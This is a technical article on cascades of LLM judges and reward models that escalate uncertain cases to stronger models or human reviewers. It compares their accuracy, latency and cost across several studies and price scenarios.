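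Li and colleagues also ran 21 openly available decision models on the same cases, and six were about as accurate as Jev. The best, a 27-billion-parameter version of Perplexity's Decider, was right on 89.0% of the 4,850 cases, compared with 88.3% for Jev on single calls. It was also slightly better at separating its errors from its correct answers, with an AUROC of 0.84 against 0.82. Nobody has yet measured how these candidates perform as the first stage of a cascade on these benchmarks.

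### How long a verdict takes

An escalated case takes as long as both judges combined. If they take t1 and t2 seconds, the average time per case is t1 + e1·t2, so the break-even rule for time has the same form as the one for cost. In the live run on 510 pairs, Jev's accepted verdicts took a median of 0.18 seconds, and GPT-6 Astra alone took 2.10. Using these medians, the cascade is faster on average at any escalation rate below about 91%.

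The median time changes more abruptly. In this run the cascade escalated 46.5% of the pairs, so Jev alone decided more than half of them and the median was 0.27 seconds. In the test on new workloads it escalated 74%, so the typical case waited for GPT-6 Astra and the median was 1.87 seconds, compared with 1.91 for GPT-6 Astra alone. On the new JudgeBench pairs it escalated 89% and was slightly slower than GPT-6 Astra (2.41 seconds against 2.35).

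A cascade speeds up the slowest cases only a little, because most of them are escalated. In the run on 510 pairs, 95% of verdicts arrived within 4.26 seconds from the cascade and 4.49 seconds from GPT-6 Astra. A cascade therefore helps operators who need a quick typical response more than those who must wait for a whole batch to finish.

### A reward model that asks a strong judge

Speed matters most during training, when a chatbot writes several replies to each prompt and cannot learn from them until they are scored. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a cascade for this setting in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. First, a reward model with 8 billion parameters compares two replies and returns a single number. The fallback judge is DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before it answers.

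The deferral rule measures how unfamiliar a pair is. The reward model converts each pair into a list of numbers, φ, and calculates

uncertainty = √(1 + λ·φᵀΣφ)

The matrix Σ comes from the training data. It makes the uncertainty small for pairs that resemble many training pairs and large for pairs that don't, and λ sets its scale. Pairs with uncertainty above a threshold, such as 1.35, go to DeepSeek-R1.

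Xu and colleagues' rule is meant to estimate the gain from escalating, which is different from confidence in the verdict. A reward model may give two replies nearly equal scores because people would disagree about them, and Xu and colleagues expect a stronger judge to help little in that case. They expect it to help more when the reward model has seen too few similar examples.

They compared it with sending the same number of random pairs. The times are for judging the whole benchmark.

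| Benchmark | Sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, most uncertain | Accuracy, random | Time, most uncertain | Time, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 107 s | 107 s |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 245 s | 208 s |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 s | 541 s |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1,113 s | 1,113 s |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 518 s | 518 s |
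| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 1,113 s | 1,093 s |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 s | 2,615 s |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 5,642 s | 5,642 s |

On RewardBench, sending the 9.2% most uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1 gave about the same accuracy as sending 42.5% at random, in less than half the time. On RM-Bench, sending the 44.1% most uncertain pairs beat sending the same number at random by 4.8 points. Uncertain pairs take DeepSeek-R1 longer, though, so the lead for the same amount of time is smaller, at about 3.4 points. The 3.4 is an estimate, based on linear interpolation between random escalation's last two results to get its accuracy at 3,007 seconds.

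Unlike the Jev cascade, this one stayed less accurate than its fallback judge on both benchmarks. At the highest escalation rate below 100%, it closed 86% of the gap on RewardBench and 69% on RM-Bench. The reward model was right on only 68% of RM-Bench pairs, so it still made many errors on the pairs that weren't escalated.

Xu and colleagues then used the cascade to train a chatbot on about 20,000 prompts, with four replies to each. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, the chatbot's win rate against a reference model was 24.5% before training and 28.1% after training with the reward model alone. The win rate rose to 29.8% when 18.3% of the pairs were sent to DeepSeek-R1, but was 28.5% when a similar number of pairs were chosen at random.

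These differences are too small to support firm conclusions. Randomly escalating 6.4% of the pairs produced a worse chatbot (26.5%) than escalating none, although verdicts from a better judge should have helped, so differences of one or two points may be due to chance. The researchers also didn't train a chatbot on DeepSeek-R1's verdicts alone, so the experiment can't show how much of the possible improvement the cascade achieved.

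### What the 2024 cascade cost

Jung and colleagues report that their cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 cut costs by up to 40%. The saving depends on how many times their "simulated annotators" method runs each judge per case. The table shows the results for a target of 85% agreement with people. A cost of 1 is the cost of calling GPT-4 once on every case.

| Runs per judge | GPT-4 on every case | Cascade | Coverage of the cascade |
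|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.655 | 60.9% |
| 2 | 2.000 | 1.288 | 61.5% |
| 3 | 3.000 | 1.920 | 62.1% |
| 5 | 5.000 | 2.849 | 63.2% |

With one run per judge, the cascade costs about a third less than running GPT-4 once. With five runs per judge, it costs almost three times as much as running GPT-4 once, though still less than running GPT-4 five times. Few operators would run GPT-4 five times, since doing so raised its agreement with people only from 77.8% to 78.5%.

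The costs include only payments to OpenAI, so the runs of Mistral-7B count as free. The cascade's cost also covers fewer verdicts, because it leaves more than a third of the cases undecided, while GPT-4 alone judges every case. However, the cascade meets the 85% target, which GPT-4 alone misses.

Those undecided cases account for most of the cost. In the five-run version, GPT-4, the last judge, produced 17.5% of the final verdicts but judged about 48% of all cases, because it also had to judge every case that stayed undecided. A budget based on its share of the verdicts would be much too low.

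Loosening the target to 80% agreement makes the cascade far cheaper. The version with one run per judge then settled 77.6% of the cases at a cost of 0.215. This figure seems slightly too low, because GPT-4 calls for the 22.4% of cases left undecided would alone cost 0.224 if those cases were of average length. A second cascade, which replaced GPT-4 with cheaper models, settled 68.3% of the cases at a cost of 0.126.

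### Adding people

If people judge the undecided cases, the bill changes completely. Let h be the price of one human verdict, measured in GPT-4 calls. At the 85% target, the cost per case is

one run per judge: 0.655 + 0.391·h

five runs per judge: 2.849 + 0.368·h

| Price of a human verdict, in GPT-4 calls | One run, then people | Five runs, then people | Full human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6 | 6.5 | 10 |
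| 100 | 39.8 | 39.6 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 391.7 | 370.8 | 1,000 |

If a human verdict costs as much as 100 model calls, the one-run and five-run versions each cost about 40 calls per case, 60% less than full human review. Five runs are cheaper than one only if a human verdict costs more than about 95 calls, because the four extra runs save only 23 human reviews per 1,000 cases.

The same reasoning reverses the ranking of the two cascades at the 80% target. The cascade without GPT-4 saves 0.089 calls per case but leaves 93 more cases per 1,000 for people to judge, so it is more expensive overall once a human verdict costs more than about one GPT-4 call.

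Jung and colleagues paid their annotators $15 an hour to compare chatbot replies and told them to check facts with outside tools where necessary. If a comparison takes three minutes, which is our assumption, each human verdict costs $0.75 before any fees for recruitment or checking. The same amount would pay for about 62 calls to GPT-6 Astra or 123 calls to GPT-5.6 Sol at their 2026 prices.

Suppose a cascade with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol as its last judge had the same coverage and relative costs as the 2024 cascade. Full human review of 1,000 cases would cost $750. For the same 1,000 cases, the cascade and its reviewers would cost about $301 using GPT-6 Astra with one run per judge, and $311 with five. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, they would cost about $297 with one run and $293 with five, so five runs would be slightly cheaper. Today's judges would probably leave fewer cases undecided, which would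 lower all four totals. Using specialists as reviewers would raise the totals. For example, a doctor at $150 an hour would cost $7.50 per verdict, and the total would then depend almost entirely on the number of reviews.

Under full human review, single reviewers would match the majority on about 87% of all cases if the agreement rates given earlier (90.2% on settled cases and 81.5% on undecided ones) also hold at the 85% target. The cascade with one run per judge agreed with people on 85.2% of the cases it settled, so it would reach about 84% overall if single reviewers handled the rest. Full human review would give about 30 more correct verdicts per 1,000 cases for $449 more, or roughly $15 each. This estimate is rough because the reviewers' agreement rates come from a cascade with a stricter target and overstate how accurate individual reviewers are.

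Human review can also cancel the saving over a single model. On the 1,610 pairs, the cascade from Jev to GPT-6 Astra costs about $7.14 less per 1,000 than GPT-6 Astra alone. At $0.75 per review, having people review ten of every 1,000 pairs uses up that saving. If an operator sends more than 1% of cases to reviewers, the cascade costs more than GPT-6 Astra alone, and the operator has to show that the reviews improve accuracy.

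### What falling model prices change

If all model prices fall by the same factor, a cascade saves less money but the same percentage. If only the fallback judge gets cheaper, the percentage saved also falls. The next table shows this second case for the cascade from Jev to GPT-6 Astra. It keeps Jev's price at $0.088 per 1,000 pairs and assumes that judging the escalated pairs still costs 41% of what GPT-6 Astra would cost for all pairs.

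| Fallback price per 1,000 | Break-even escalation rate | Saving | Saving per million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12.18 | 99.3% | 59% | $7,140 |
| $1.22 | 92.8% | 52% | $630 |
| $0.12 | 28% | None | −$16 |

If the fallback judge were ten times cheaper, the cascade would save nearly the same percentage but far less money. Those savings have to cover the labels used to choose the threshold, and 100 labels at $0.75 each cost $75. The cascade recovers this after about 10,500 pairs at the present fallback price, but would need nearly 120,000 at the lower price. Every new type of case may also need new labels.

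In the price panel of Li and colleagues, however, the cost of 1,000 judgments rises with each newer OpenAI model, from $1.95 for GPT-4.1 to $4.19 for GPT-5.2, $6.09 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $12.18 for GPT-6 Astra. Accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 71.7% for GPT-4.1 to 93.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-6 Astra scored no higher. Operators who always use the newest model as their fallback judge will keep seeing large savings from a cascade. Some could save as much by switching to an older or cheaper model, if tests show that it judges their cases equally well.

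Using cheaper models does little to reduce the cost of a cascade that ends with human review. Model calls account for about $8 of the $301 total above, so even free models would leave about $293. The total falls substantially only if the models can settle more cases at the same accuracy or reviewers can judge each case faster.
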